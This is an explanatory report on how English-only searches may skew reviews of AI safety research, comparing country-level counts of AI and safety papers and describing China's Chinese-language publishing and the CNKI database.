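# AI research in China and the missing non-English literature in reviews of AI safety

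## What AI safety reviews are and why language matters to them

AI safety research is work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. It is published in conference papers, journal articles, preprints and company reports. China publishes more AI research than any other country, and some of that research exists only in Chinese. People who want an overview of the field usually read literature reviews, which summarize what other researchers have found, instead of the individual papers. The people who write these reviews mostly search English-language databases. This may distort the reviews, depending on what the missing papers contain and how papers are selected for review.

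### Two definitions of AI safety research

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the philosophical worries of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that superintelligent AI, far more capable than people, could threaten human survival, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned the worry into a technical agenda. Its five problems included reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. The narrow definition of AI safety research stays close to these origins. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used it to classify conference papers, counting research that aims to align, interpret or secure highly capable systems against misalignment (roughly, a system pursuing goals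 its makers did not intend), misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. They chose this definition because the companies that build the most advanced models use it in their safety policies.

Under the broad definition in *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI, including bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend this view partly on practical grounds, since the boundary of a field affects which researchers policymakers listen to. Broad definitions also differ in what they include. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on AI research, counts work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias but leaves out most work on privacy. The choice of definition greatly affects how many papers count as safety research.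 Among 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, Silva and Oduro found 2,182 on safety in the narrow sense, rising from 0.5% of papers in the first year to 6.4% in the last. They classified another 4,226 as AI ethics. Counting just the ethics papers on fairness and privacy, about 2,750 of them, as safety research would more than double the size of the field.

### What a review does

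AI safety has no journal of record and, as ETO points out, no single category in the main research repositories, so reviewers have to assemble the literature before they can describe it. Some reviews map the topics that papers cover. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collected 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics. The ethics papers focused on injustice and tangible harms, the safety papers focused on anticipating risks from AI capabilities, and both raised concerns about transparency and weak governance. Other reviews pool results. If ten studies each measure how often a defense stops an attack, a meta-analysis combines their results into one weighted average, called the pooled estimate.

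Reviews also identify gaps in research. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted dealt mainly with control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biorisk. A funder might take that as a reason to pay for such work. But claims that research is missing are the most vulnerable to a narrow search, because one overlooked paper can refute the claim that nobody has studied something, though it would barely change an average over hundreds of studies. Silva and Oduro looked at ten conferences, all of which publish in English, so their figure describes only those conferences.

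Governments rely on reviews too. The countries at the 2023 summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a series of them. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to the report's advisory panel.

Reviews come in two main types, narrative and systematic. *SANRA*, a 2019 paper on judging the quality of narrative reviews, defines them as attempts to summarize a literature without an explicitly systematic method, above all in the search. In a systematic review, the reviewers state in advance where they will search and what they will accept, so that others can repeat the process. According to *Can Systematic Reviews Inform GMO Risk Assessment and Risk Management?*, narrative reviewers often ask broad questions and seldom report their method,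 while systematic reviewers ask a focused question and try to find as many relevant studies as possible. *Systematic vs. Narrative Reviews in Sport and Exercise Psychology* defends narrative reviews as a way to build understanding and theory, and notes that some also use systematic searches. The difference matters for language because readers can look up which databases and search terms were used in a systematic review, but often cannot tell whether a narrative reviewer looked at Chinese papers and found nothing useful or did not look at them at all.

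### The stages of a systematic review

*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items that a systematic review should report. The list is meant mainly for medicine, but reviews in other fields follow much the same steps. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) shows how such a review is done in AI safety.

Reviewers start with research questions. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh asked which risks safety research addresses over the life of an AI system and what remedies it proposes. Reviewers then choose bibliographic databases, which are searchable indexes of publications. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose Web of Science and Scopus because both reach beyond computer science. This is the first step at which a review can miss a paper in another language. The search cannot find a journal article if neither database indexes the journal. China has its own large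 commercial database, CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure), for Chinese-language journals, theses and conference papers.

The next step is to choose a search string, the combination of words that a record must contain. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh required a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for some part of a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". They searched titles, abstracts and authors' keywords. All the words are English, so a Chinese-language paper matches only if the database holds English text for it. Many papers in other languages have none. Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland (2016), in *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*, sampled documents on nature conservation and found that 48% of those in Spanish and 35% of those in Japanese had neither an English title nor an English abstract. They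 did not sample Chinese documents. A search can also miss papers that do have English titles. When the group searched Google Scholar for the English titles of six of Amano's own Japanese papers, they did not find four of them.

Reviewers then screen the papers by reading titles and abstracts and discarding those that are plainly irrelevant. A reviewer who cannot read Chinese may discard a Chinese-language paper without assessing its relevance. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had 2,666 papers from databases and another 117 from snowballing, which means following citations to and from papers already found. Snowballing reaches a Chinese-language paper only if a paper in the citation chain cites it, or if it cites a paper in the chain and the index records the link.

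The reviewers then read the full texts of the remaining papers and apply the eligibility criteria, the rules by which a review accepts or rejects a paper. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who used the same criteria in both rounds of reading, rejected papers that were not mainly about AI, that gave no clear safety motive, or that applied only to one narrow use. They kept 383, about one in seven. None of their criteria concerns language. Other reviewers add a language rule, usually "English only". Cochrane, an organization that sets standards for medical reviews, asks reviewers to think carefully about bias and equity before they do this. Arber, Wood and Miller, in *Other limits*, treat searching and inclusion as separate decisions. Reviewers can search without a language limit even when they cannot translate, and then list the papers they had to leave out.

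A review with no written rule against non-English papers may still leave them out. In *How Often Do Systematic Reviews Exclude Articles Not Published in English?*, Jackson and Kuriyama (2019) checked 250 medical reviews. In 84, the reviewers openly excluded non-English papers. Another 80 had no statement about language and included no non-English papers. The remaining 86 reported a search without language restriction, but only 19 of those included a non-English trial. Sometimes there may have been none to find, but a database or search string can exclude papers as effectively as a rule. The term "language restriction" here therefore covers exclusion by a rule, a database or a search string.

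The last two stages are extraction and synthesis. In extraction, reviewers collect the same information from every paper. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded dates, affiliations and citation counts, and labeled each paper by problem and method. This requires the full text, so reviewers may still exclude a paper with an English abstract and a Chinese body. In synthesis, reviewers combine what they have collected. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted their papers by eight types of risk and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. No paper is excluded for its language at this stage, but by then readers cannot see what is missing.

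If the papers missing from a review resemble those it includes, the review loses some precision and little else. Language bias is the error that arises when papers left out because of their language differ from the included ones, which is why Canada's Drug Agency (CDA-AMC) warns in *English-Language Restriction When Conducting Systematic Review-based Meta-analyses* that English-only reviews can reach erroneous conclusions.

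### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI safety overlooks China may have quite different problems in mind. Some invented papers help to separate them.

Suppose a group in Hangzhou writes a paper in English on detecting hidden triggers in image classifiers and presents it at an international conference. This is a Chinese-authored paper, meaning one with at least one author at an institution in China. Scopus indexes it, so a systematic database search would find it. But almost nobody abroad cites it, and a reviewer who relied on snowballing might therefore miss it.

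Suppose an engineer at a hospital in Chengdu publishes a study on how often a triage model fails for patients from rural clinics. It is a Chinese-language paper, meaning that its main text is in Chinese (some such papers also have an English title and abstract). CNKI includes it but no Western database does, so a reviewer can't find it in Scopus with any search terms. The reviewer needs access to CNKI and someone who reads Chinese.

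A team in Toronto tests whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison. The team sends 500 requests in English, reports that the model refused 99% of them, and publishes in English. Nobody has tried the same requests in Chinese. Someone has to run that experiment to fill the gap, because there is no paper for a better search to find.

One of these problems can be mistaken for another. If a laboratory in Beijing ran the chatbot test in Chinese and published the results only in Chinese, a reviewer using English-language databases would wrongly report that the test had never been run. Language also affects counts of papers. The country table in ETO's *AI safety* covers English-language articles with at least one author at an organization in the country, so China's total would include the Hangzhou paper but not the Chengdu paper.

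### Avian flu in Chinese pigs, 2004

Amano and colleagues mention a case from outside AI in which an overlooked paper might have mattered a great deal. In 2004 the avian flu strain H5N1 was spreading through southeast Asia. More than 100 million chickens had been destroyed because of it, and Vietnam and Thailand had reported 37 human infections, 26 of them fatal. The virus did not pass easily between people, but virologists worried about pigs, because a pig can catch human and avian flu at the same time, and the two viruses can then exchange genes and produce a strain that spreads among humans.

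In January 2004, a Chinese veterinary journal published a paper by Chen Hualan, a virologist at the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute, and her colleagues, reporting H5N1 in pigs in southeast China. A second paper followed in May. The January abstract ended with a call for "urgent attention" to pandemic preparedness, according to *Bird flu data languish in Chinese journals* (Cyranoski, 2004), a *Nature* news story, but the results attracted no notice abroad. Chen presented them at a symposium in Beijing on August 20. The same day, a notice in the World Health Organization's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) stated that natural infection of pigs with H5N1 "has not been previously reported", although the January paper had come out seven months earlier. WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization hurried to get translations.

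Amano and colleagues attribute the oversight to the language of the journals, which is probably a large part of the explanation but not all of it. The journal printed short abstracts in English, as the trade news site eFeedLink (2004) reported, so foreign readers could have found some information. Officials inside China had also missed the news. CIDRAP News' *China confirms avian flu in pigs, but clarification needed* (2004) reports that the agriculture ministry considered the finding public since early that year, while the FAO had received no official report and a press officer at China's own health ministry, who would not have needed a translation, was surprised to hear of it.

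The danger seems to have been smaller than it first appeared. CIDRAP News' *China says no pigs currently carry avian flu virus* (2004) reports that, within a week, the agriculture ministry said the two virus strains came from pig samples taken from 2001 to 2003 and suggested incidental infection with a duck virus. The ministry also said that heavy surveillance since then had found no more. WHO said it was difficult to assess the consequences for public health from so few studies. Neither WHO nor the FAO had been conducting a systematic review, and none of these accounts describes harm from the delay. But WHO had said publicly that nobody had reported such an infection, although a journal had published the report in January.

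## How much AI and AI safety research comes from China and other countries

Estimates of China's lead in AI research vary widely, mostly because analysts use different counting methods. For 2024, two analyses of the same database put China's share of papers at 18% and 33%. In AI safety research, the United States leads China, by a wide margin in one of the largest counts.

### How analysts count papers by country

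An analyst starts by choosing a corpus, the collection of records to count. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest in a yearly series from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly papers, and covers only publications in English. ETO combines OpenAlex with four other sources. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the merged corpus holds over 280 million articles from all fields. ETO's software removes duplicates by comparing titles, abstracts, reference lists and identifiers. This works less well when one source has a paper's title in Chinese and another has it in English, so ETO may occasionally count the same paper twice. ETO also warns that the corpus lacks many Chinese publications because they appear only in journals that its sources do not carry.

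Analysts then use software to decide which papers are about AI, because there are too many to read. Stanford HAI used a program that compares each paper's title and abstract with a list of 15,000 computer science topics. ETO trained its models on arXiv preprints, which authors tag by subject and editors retag when the tags are wrong. It then ran the models on every article since 2010 with an English title or abstract, so a paper with neither could not be counted. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) included only papers that OpenAlex had labelled "AI" or "machine learning". A computer vision paper with neither label would be in ETO's count but not in Hung's.

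Analysts assign papers to countries by where each author works, regardless of nationality, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American. ETO looks up each institution in a public registry of research organizations and uses its own model for those not listed. Even so, 28% of the distinct organizations in its corpus have no country, and 21% of the articles have no author data. OpenAlex, which supplied Stanford HAI's country data, sometimes infers a missing affiliation from the author's other recent papers.

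Counts by country also depend on how joint papers are credited. Hung describes a paper with six authors, four in the US, one in China and one in France. Under full counting, each country gets credit for one paper. Under fractional counting, the US gets four sixths of a paper and China and France get one sixth each. Hung prefers fractional counting because it avoids counting a paper twice. CSET, the research center at Georgetown University that maintains the merged corpus with ETO, prefers full counting because outsiders can't see how much each author contributed. The choice affects many highly cited AI papers. CSET found that US–China collaborations made up 28% of such papers from the US in 2021 and about 17% of those from China.

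Finally, turning the counts into shares requires a denominator. ETO uses full counting and divides by the number of articles, so countries' shares can add up to more than 100%. Stanford HAI also uses full counting, but the shares in its country chart add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that it divides by the total number of credits. Hung's shares add up to 100% across countries, so none of the total is assigned to papers whose country is unknown.

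If the six-author paper were the only AI paper in the world, ETO's method would give both the US and China a 100% share. Stanford HAI's would give each of them 33%, and Hung's would give the US 67% and China 17%.

These choices can change which country leads. CSET compared its 2018 to 2022 results for machine learning and natural language processing with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. ASPI took its papers from Web of Science, selected them by keyword and used fractional counting. It found that Chinese researchers had published more of the highly cited papers in machine learning than US researchers had, and about as many in natural language processing. CSET used its own corpus, a field classifier and full counting, and found the US ahead in both. The two also ranked citations against different sets of papers. Because their methods differed in all four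 ways, the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

### China's share of AI research

Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. China had 17.76% of them, Europe 11.05%, India 7.55% and the United States 7.29%. The largest category, at 39.25%, was publications whose country was unknown.

China's share of the publications with a known country is therefore much higher:

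17.76 ÷ (100 − 39.25) = 17.76 ÷ 60.75 = 29.2%

The same calculation gives Europe 18.2%, India 12.4% and the US 12.0%. It assumes that publications of unknown origin are spread across countries in the same proportions as the rest. That may be wrong, because missing affiliations could be more common in some countries. Affiliations go missing, for example, when authors leave out their institution or write its name in an unusual way. From the data alone, China's share could be anywhere from 17.76%, if none of the unknown publications were Chinese, to 57%, if all of them were, though neither extreme is plausible.

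The unknown category also makes it hard to compare years. Stanford HAI reports that this category jumped in 2024, probably because of changes in the metadata. Such a jump lowers every country's share, even if no country published less. The US share of publications fell by three percentage points that year, while its share of citations fell only from 13.03% to 12.6%, so part of the fall in publication share may be an artifact of the larger unknown category.

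ETO counted 459,932 articles with an author in China from 2019 to 2024, which is 25% of the world total, and 261,681 with an author in the US, or 14%. The 25% falls between Stanford HAI's raw and adjusted figures, and the two sources can be roughly reconciled. ETO's total also includes an unreported number of articles without a known country, so China's share of the rest must be above 25%. The 25% is an average over six years in which China's output grew by 119% and US output by 35%. If both grew at a steady rate, China published about 2.2 times as many articles as the US in 2024, close to the ratio of 2.4 in Stanford HAI's data.

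Hung put China's share of AI publications at 33.12% in 2024, using the same database as Stanford HAI. Most of the gap between Stanford HAI's 17.76% and Hung's 33.12% disappears when publications of unknown origin are excluded, and the remaining four points presumably come from the different classifiers and counting rules. Fractional counting tends to favor countries whose researchers write fewer papers with foreign co-authors, and China seems to be one of them. China's lead is recent in Hung's data. Its share was 4.90% in 2000 and 20.63% in 2020, and the provisional figure for 2025 is 35.91%.

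According to Research Information's *China outpacing rest of the world in AI research*, a 2025 report by the research technology company Digital Science found that China published as many AI papers in 2024 as the US, the UK and the European Union combined, and received more than 40% of the world's citation attention. Daniel Hook, the company's chief executive, used a different database, Dimensions, and counted only about 60,000 AI publications in 2024, less than a quarter of Stanford HAI's 258,000. His selection must therefore have been much narrower, so shares of the two totals are not comparable. Other data support the comparison with the US and Europe fairly well. In Stanford HAI's data, the US and Europe together had 18.34% of publications and China had 17.76%. In Hung's provisional data for 2025, the US, the UK and the EU together had 27.15%, and China's share was well above that.

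| Count | Years | Papers of unknown country | China | US | China's output relative to the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 2024 | In the total | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 times |
| Stanford HAI, adjusted | 2024 | Removed | 29.2% | 12.0% | 2.4 times |
| ETO | 2019–2024 | In the total | 25% | 14% | 1.8 times |
| Hung | 2025 (provisional) | Apparently removed | 35.9% | 12.0% | 3.0 times |

The ratio in the last column is a better guide than the shares because it doesn't depend on their denominator. China publishes at least 1.5 times as much as the US by every count, and more than twice as much by the most recent counts.

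The picture is less clear for citations. Chinese publications received 20.6% of AI citations in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, ahead of Europe with 19.5% and the US with 12.6%. But among the 100 most-cited publications of that year, 46 had an author in the US and 41 had an author in China. In 2021 the figures were 64 and 33. ETO uses a looser threshold, the most-cited tenth of each year's articles, of which China accounts for 33% and the US for 24%. China leads by this measure in large part because it publishes more articles. About 13% of its articles reach the top tenth, compared with 16% of American ones.

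Analysts also disagree about the average paper. In ETO's data, American AI articles average 33.9 citations and Chinese ones 22.3. Hung found that Chinese papers overtook American ones on this measure around 2018 or 2019, and that by 2025 they averaged about 38 citations, compared with 15 for American papers. The 2025 figures deserve some caution because papers published that year have had little time to collect citations. Still, Chinese AI research as a whole is hard to overlook in English-language databases. CSET found that much of the rise in China's highly cited papers came from work without foreign co-authors, so the rise isn't just a by-product of collaboration with the West.

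### Other countries and regions

India is the third-largest producer of AI research in ETO's table, with 186,797 articles from 2019 to 2024, or 10% of the total. Its output tripled over the period. In Stanford HAI's figures for 2024, India is slightly ahead of the US. Indian researchers publish mainly in English, so an English-only count should miss little of their work. Their articles attract relatively few citations, averaging 11.4 in ETO's data, and only about 6% are among the most-cited 10%.

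The UK follows with 77,219 articles, then Germany with 66,723, Japan with 57,389 and South Korea with 47,772. Canada, Italy and France each have between 40,000 and 45,000. By Hung's count, Japan's share of AI publications fell from 8.87% in 2000 to 3.13% in 2025, Germany's from 6.42% to 2.82% and France's from 4.82% to 1.66%, while South Korea's rose from 1.80% to 2.99%. According to ETO, output still grew in Japan and France between 2019 and 2024, by 14% and 11%, but it grew faster in the rest of the world.

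The English-language counts are minimums for countries where researchers also publish in another language. In ETO's corpus, which covers all fields, 30% of articles have a title in a language other than English. Among these languages, Japanese is the most common for titles and Chinese for abstracts. ETO has not translated all of these records, because doing so would cost too much.

Stanford HAI also breaks down its 2024 figures by region. The unknown category is slightly smaller in this chart, at 37.33%. Among AI publications with a known region, East Asia and the Pacific produced 42% and Europe and Central Asia 22%. South Asia and North America produced 13% each, the Middle East and North Africa 7%, Latin America and the Caribbean 2%, and Sub-Saharan Africa a little over 1%. The data cover only English, so the figure for Latin America leaves out work that researchers there published only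 in Spanish or Portuguese. It is unclear how much that work would add, but because the region's share is only 2%, even a modest number of papers would make a visible difference.

### AI safety research

ETO's figures for AI safety look quite different. For 2019 to 2024, ETO counted 11,829 safety articles with an author in the US and 6,772 with an author in China, or 21% and 12% of the world total. ETO's country table doesn't give the total, but these shares imply about 56,000 articles, roughly 3% of all AI research.

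Safety, as ETO defines it, accounts for 4.5% of AI articles from the US (11,829 of 261,681) and 1.5% of those from China (6,772 of 459,932).

| Country | AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Safety as a share of AI | Growth in safety articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5% | 66% |
| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5% | 365% |
| Germany | 66,723 | 2,588 | 3.9% | 139% |
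| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 2,471 | 3.2% | 119% |
| India | 186,797 | 2,327 | 1.2% | 1,481% |
| Canada | 44,181 | 1,486 | 3.4% | 137% |
| France | 40,424 | 1,159 | 2.9% | 109% |
| Italy | 42,216 | 1,047 | 2.5% | 176% |
| Japan | 57,389 | 931 | 1.6% | 130% |

China's low share alone is weak evidence that its safety research is hidden in Chinese-language journals, although such a hidden literature may exist. India's share is even lower, and its researchers write mainly in English, so a country can have a low share without a language barrier. China's share may be low because a large part of its AI output is applied work in which safety rarely comes up. For example, the State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, published more AI articles in this period than Baidu or Meta.

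ETO counts 11,829 AI safety articles from the US and 6,772 from China, a difference of 5,057. If ETO missed none from the US, it would have to have missed that many from China for the two countries to be level, which would raise China's count by 75%. If safety makes up the same 1.5% of AI papers in Chinese as it does in English, there would have to be about 343,000 uncounted AI papers in Chinese, about three quarters as many as China's entire English-language output. Fewer would be enough if safety is a more common topic in Chinese-language papers. To match the US in the share of AI papers that are about safety, China would need about 14,000 more safety papers, even if its total AI output stayed the same.

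The gap between the two countries narrowed quickly over the six years. China's output of safety articles grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for the US. ETO's country table does not give yearly numbers, but if each country's output grew by a constant percentage each year, American researchers published about 1,500 safety articles in 2019 and Chinese researchers about 460. By 2024 the figures would be about 2,500 and 2,100. The US lead would have shrunk from more than three to one to about 1.2 to one, even with no Chinese-language papers counted. This is a rough estimate, and ETO cautions that the most recent two years of its data may be incomplete.

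The US also leads in highly cited safety papers. Of the most-cited tenth, 30% have an author in the US, 16% in China, 6% in the UK and 5% in Germany. Tsinghua University has 145 articles in this group, more than any other organization, followed by Carnegie Mellon University with 126. The US leads almost entirely because American researchers write more safety papers, since 13.9% of American safety articles reach the top tenth, compared with 13.5% of Chinese ones. Once a Chinese safety paper is in English and in the databases, it seems to have nearly the same chance of becoming highly cited as an American one. However, these figures do not show who is citing the Chinese papers, and much of the total could come from within China.

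ETO's earlier figures show how unstable such counts are. *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, credited the US with 30% of about 45,000 safety articles, or some 13,500. In the next year's edition, which moved the period forward by one year, the US total was only 11,829, even though the field had grown. American researchers can hardly have published that much less. The drop is more likely due to ETO's August 2025 update to its data sources and to the model that matches authors to institutions. China's share was 12% in both editions. Anyone who compared the two without knowing about the update might conclude that the US was rapidly losing its lead in safety research.

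### How ETO decides what counts as safety

All these figures depend on a classifier, a program that labels each AI article as safety research or not. ETO began with its broad definition of the field, which includes misspecified goals and value alignment. A paper that explains why a medical model flagged a scan can count as safety research, even though it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

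ETO's staff then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labeled each one by hand. To test how consistently people could apply the definition, other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of the same articles. They agreed with the first label 75% of the time and disagreed on about 64 articles, and a classifier can't resolve those disagreements.

Since 2,806 is a small number of examples for training, ETO added 15,000 unlabeled AI articles and wrote 83 rules of thumb for labeling articles. Most rules were based on particular words in the title or abstract, the venue, or the year. Others were based on groups of articles with similar wording. Software combined their results into provisional labels for the whole set, and ETO trained the final model on those labels.

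ETO tested the model on articles that its staff had labeled by hand. The model's precision was 73.1%, which means that about 73 of every 100 articles it marked as safety research really were. Its recall was 79.8%, which means that it found about 80 of every 100 safety articles. Wrongly marked articles raise the count and missed articles lower it, so the two errors partly cancel. If the same rates apply to the 6,772 Chinese articles, about 4,950 of them are safety research, and the corpus contains about 6,200 safety articles with an author in China. The same correction lowers the US count from 11,829 to about 10,800. Both counts fall by about 8%.

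That works only if the error rates are the same for both countries, and they may not be. Many of the rules look for English keywords, and Chinese authors may use different ones. In Chinese, the usual term for AI safety also covers AI security, the protection of AI systems from attack, so an author might translate it as "security" where an American would write "safety". If the classifier found only 60% of the Chinese safety articles instead of 80%, the true number of these articles would be about 8,250. China would still be behind the US, but the gap would be about half that in the published table. The error rates for ordinary AI articles may also differ from those in the test, because ETO took some of the hand-labeled articles from conferences and workshops relevant to safety.

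### Concordia AI's count of frontier safety papers

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, used much narrower criteria to count papers for *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It included only papers and preprints on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and specialized models with dangerous uses, such as those for bioengineering. It excluded research on smaller models and on topics such as data security and the theft of model weights. A paper also needed a "substantial contribution" from Chinese authors, which is a stricter test than ETO's requirement of one author at a Chinese organization.

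The previous section's hypothetical Hangzhou paper is about hidden triggers in image classifiers. ETO would probably count it as work on robustness, but Concordia would not, because an ordinary image classifier is not a frontier model.

From late 2023 to the spring of 2024, Concordia found nearly 15 such papers a month, up from an average of six in the preceding seven months. ETO counted an average of 94 safety articles a month for China over the six years it covered. The two numbers are compatible because most research on robustness, bias and explainability uses models that Concordia excludes.

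Concordia also identified 11 key research groups, mostly at universities, each with at least one senior researcher behind three or more of the papers. "Chinese" can be as hard to define as "safety", since the list includes the Beijing lab of Microsoft, an American company, and a team at ByteDance, a Chinese company, whose relevant research came from staff in the US.

The numbers have risen since then. Concordia AI announced a new edition of the report in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, on July 14, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, compared with around 36 in June 2025. It now lists 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Roughly one paper in ten had co-authors from the Shanghai AI Lab.

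Output in 2026 is almost four times what it was in early 2024. The exact growth rate is less certain because the 2024 figure is a six-month average, while the later figures are for single months, and conference deadlines can make output vary widely from month to month. Part of the growth may also come from researchers switching from small models to large ones. Concordia would have excluded a robustness study on a small model in 2023, but the same kind of study now qualifies because it uses a large one.

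Concordia's monthly totals show that Chinese groups are doing far more frontier safety research than they did two years ago. Its staff read Chinese and follow the field closely, so the count may include safety research that English-language databases miss. But the 2024 report selected papers by subject and authorship, not language, and the totals do not show how much of the research a reader of English could find, because they do not separate papers in Chinese from papers in English.

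## Which language Chinese researchers publish in, and which databases hold their work

Chinese AI researchers write most of their internationally known work in English, for conferences and the open preprint server arXiv. They also publish many journal articles and theses in Chinese. Western databases miss most of the Chinese-language journal literature, usually because they don't index it. The lack of English text is a smaller problem, since most of these articles seem to have an English title or abstract.

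### Why researchers write in English or in Chinese

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the leading conferences use English. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) examined 88,305 papers published since 2010 at 13 top AI conferences. A quarter of the papers had an author at a Chinese institution, but only 1% had a title or abstract in Chinese. On arXiv the figure was 2%. These papers also help careers. Plaintext Group's *Understanding Chinese Tech in AI Research* points to Chinese scientists who list them as accomplishments on their personal websites, and to the 2017 national AI plan, which used the number of published papers as a measure of progress.

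Promotion rules also encouraged researchers to publish in English. For years, many Chinese universities tied jobs and bonuses to papers in journals covered by the Science Citation Index (part of Web of Science), most of which are in English. In February 2020 the education and science ministries told universities to stop treating counts of such papers as a direct measure of merit. The science ministry also asked that domestic journals account for at least a third of the representative papers researchers submit for evaluation. But domestic journals can publish in English, and the same rules gave credit for talks at top conferences in China or abroad. The reform therefore probably gave AI researchers little new reason to publish in Chinese.

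Publishing in Chinese can still help a career. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists seven journal rankings that Chinese institutions use to evaluate research. One of the oldest, Peking University Library's *A Guide to the Core Journals of China*, covers only Chinese-language journals from the mainland. Chinese is also still the main language of journal publishing in the natural sciences in China. In 2023, Chinese-language scientific journals published about 997,300 articles, while researchers in China published about 728,700 in Science Citation Index journals, so roughly 58% of the combined total was in Chinese. The share for AI is probably lower, because neither figure includes the conference papers and preprints the field relies on.

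In 2026 a dispute over sanctions threatened NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference and one of the main English-language outlets for AI research. On March 23 its organizers published a handbook that tied submissions to US sanctions law, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a US government database of sanctioned entities. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the database includes dozens of Chinese entities, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. On March 25 the China Computer Federation called on researchers to stop submitting papers to the conference and reviewing for it. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

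The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, announced its own boycott on March 27. It stopped taking applications for travel money and said that NeurIPS 2026 papers would not count as representative achievements in its projects, according to AcademicJobs' *CAST Halts NeurIPS 2026 Funding for Chinese Scholars Over US Sanctions Clash*. The NeurIPS organizers apologized and changed their policy the same day, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

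It is unclear how many researchers stayed away after that. Even a complete boycott would not necessarily have led them to publish in Chinese, because they could have sent the same English manuscripts to another international conference or posted them on arXiv. A reviewer could still have found many of those papers by searching arXiv or a broad database, but would have missed them by searching only the NeurIPS proceedings.

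### Which safety research appears in Chinese

No one seems to have counted AI safety papers by language, so the best available evidence is who does the research and where they usually publish.

Technical research on large models comes mostly from university and company laboratories that also publish at international conferences, so much of it should be in English. Tsinghua University's lead in highly cited safety articles supports this, because ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract.

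CSET found that from 2010 to 2020, researchers at the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, published more AI research in Chinese-language journals than in the mostly English-language journals that CSET covered. The same was true of China's security forces more broadly. By 2020, AI made up 32% of all the ministry's publications. Most of this work is probably not safety research in the narrow sense, but a broad definition would include a study of how often a police system misidentifies people. A reviewer who used only English-language databases would be unlikely to find such a study.

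Chinese students also usually write their theses in Chinese, and policy papers are likely to be in Chinese because a lawyer who proposes liability rules to Chinese officials has little reason to write in English. But a researcher who has developed a new defense against attacks on language models has reason to publish in English, so that specialists abroad will read about it. If this pattern holds, English-only reviews miss relatively little technical research on frontier models and much more about regulation, deployment and particular industries. The pattern is an inference from audiences and career incentives, though, and some researchers publish the same project in both languages.

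### CNKI and its rivals

CNKI, China's largest academic database, also holds yearbooks, newspapers, standards and patents. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) cites an estimate that CNKI holds more than 90% of scholarly work published in China. CNKI said in 2022 that about 40% of its subscription material was exclusive, according to South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*.

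CNKI's two main competitors are Wanfang Data, founded in 1993 with the backing of an institute under China's science ministry, and VIP, a company in Chongqing. For journals alone, the choice of database may matter little. Of the 1,987 core journals listed in the 2023 edition of the *Guide*, CNKI carries 1,979 and VIP carries 1,968, according to Zhang and colleagues, who also found most of the data they needed in Wanfang.

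Foreign databases depend heavily on CNKI and its competitors because Chinese journal publishing is so fragmented. China's 5,211 scientific journals have 4,470 publishers, about 96% of which produce only one journal. Without an agreement with one of these companies, a foreign database would have to deal with thousands of universities, institutes and societies separately.

CNKI's AI holdings are large, although the available figures come from East View, the American company that distributes CNKI. Its *Rapid Developments in AI Research* counted nearly 167,000 journal articles about AI in 2021, 27,000 theses and dissertations, and 37,000 patents. CNKI added over 4,700 AI items in June 2021.

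By the previous section's rough estimate, China would need about 343,000 uncounted AI papers in Chinese to match the US in safety articles. At the pace of June 2021, CNKI would add about 338,000 AI items in six years. This comparison favors China because East View's monthly figure includes patents, June may be a busy month when many students graduate, and ETO has already counted some of the articles. Output may have grown since 2021, though. The missing papers could close much of the gap, but they would close all of it only under favorable assumptions.

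### Counts that include CNKI

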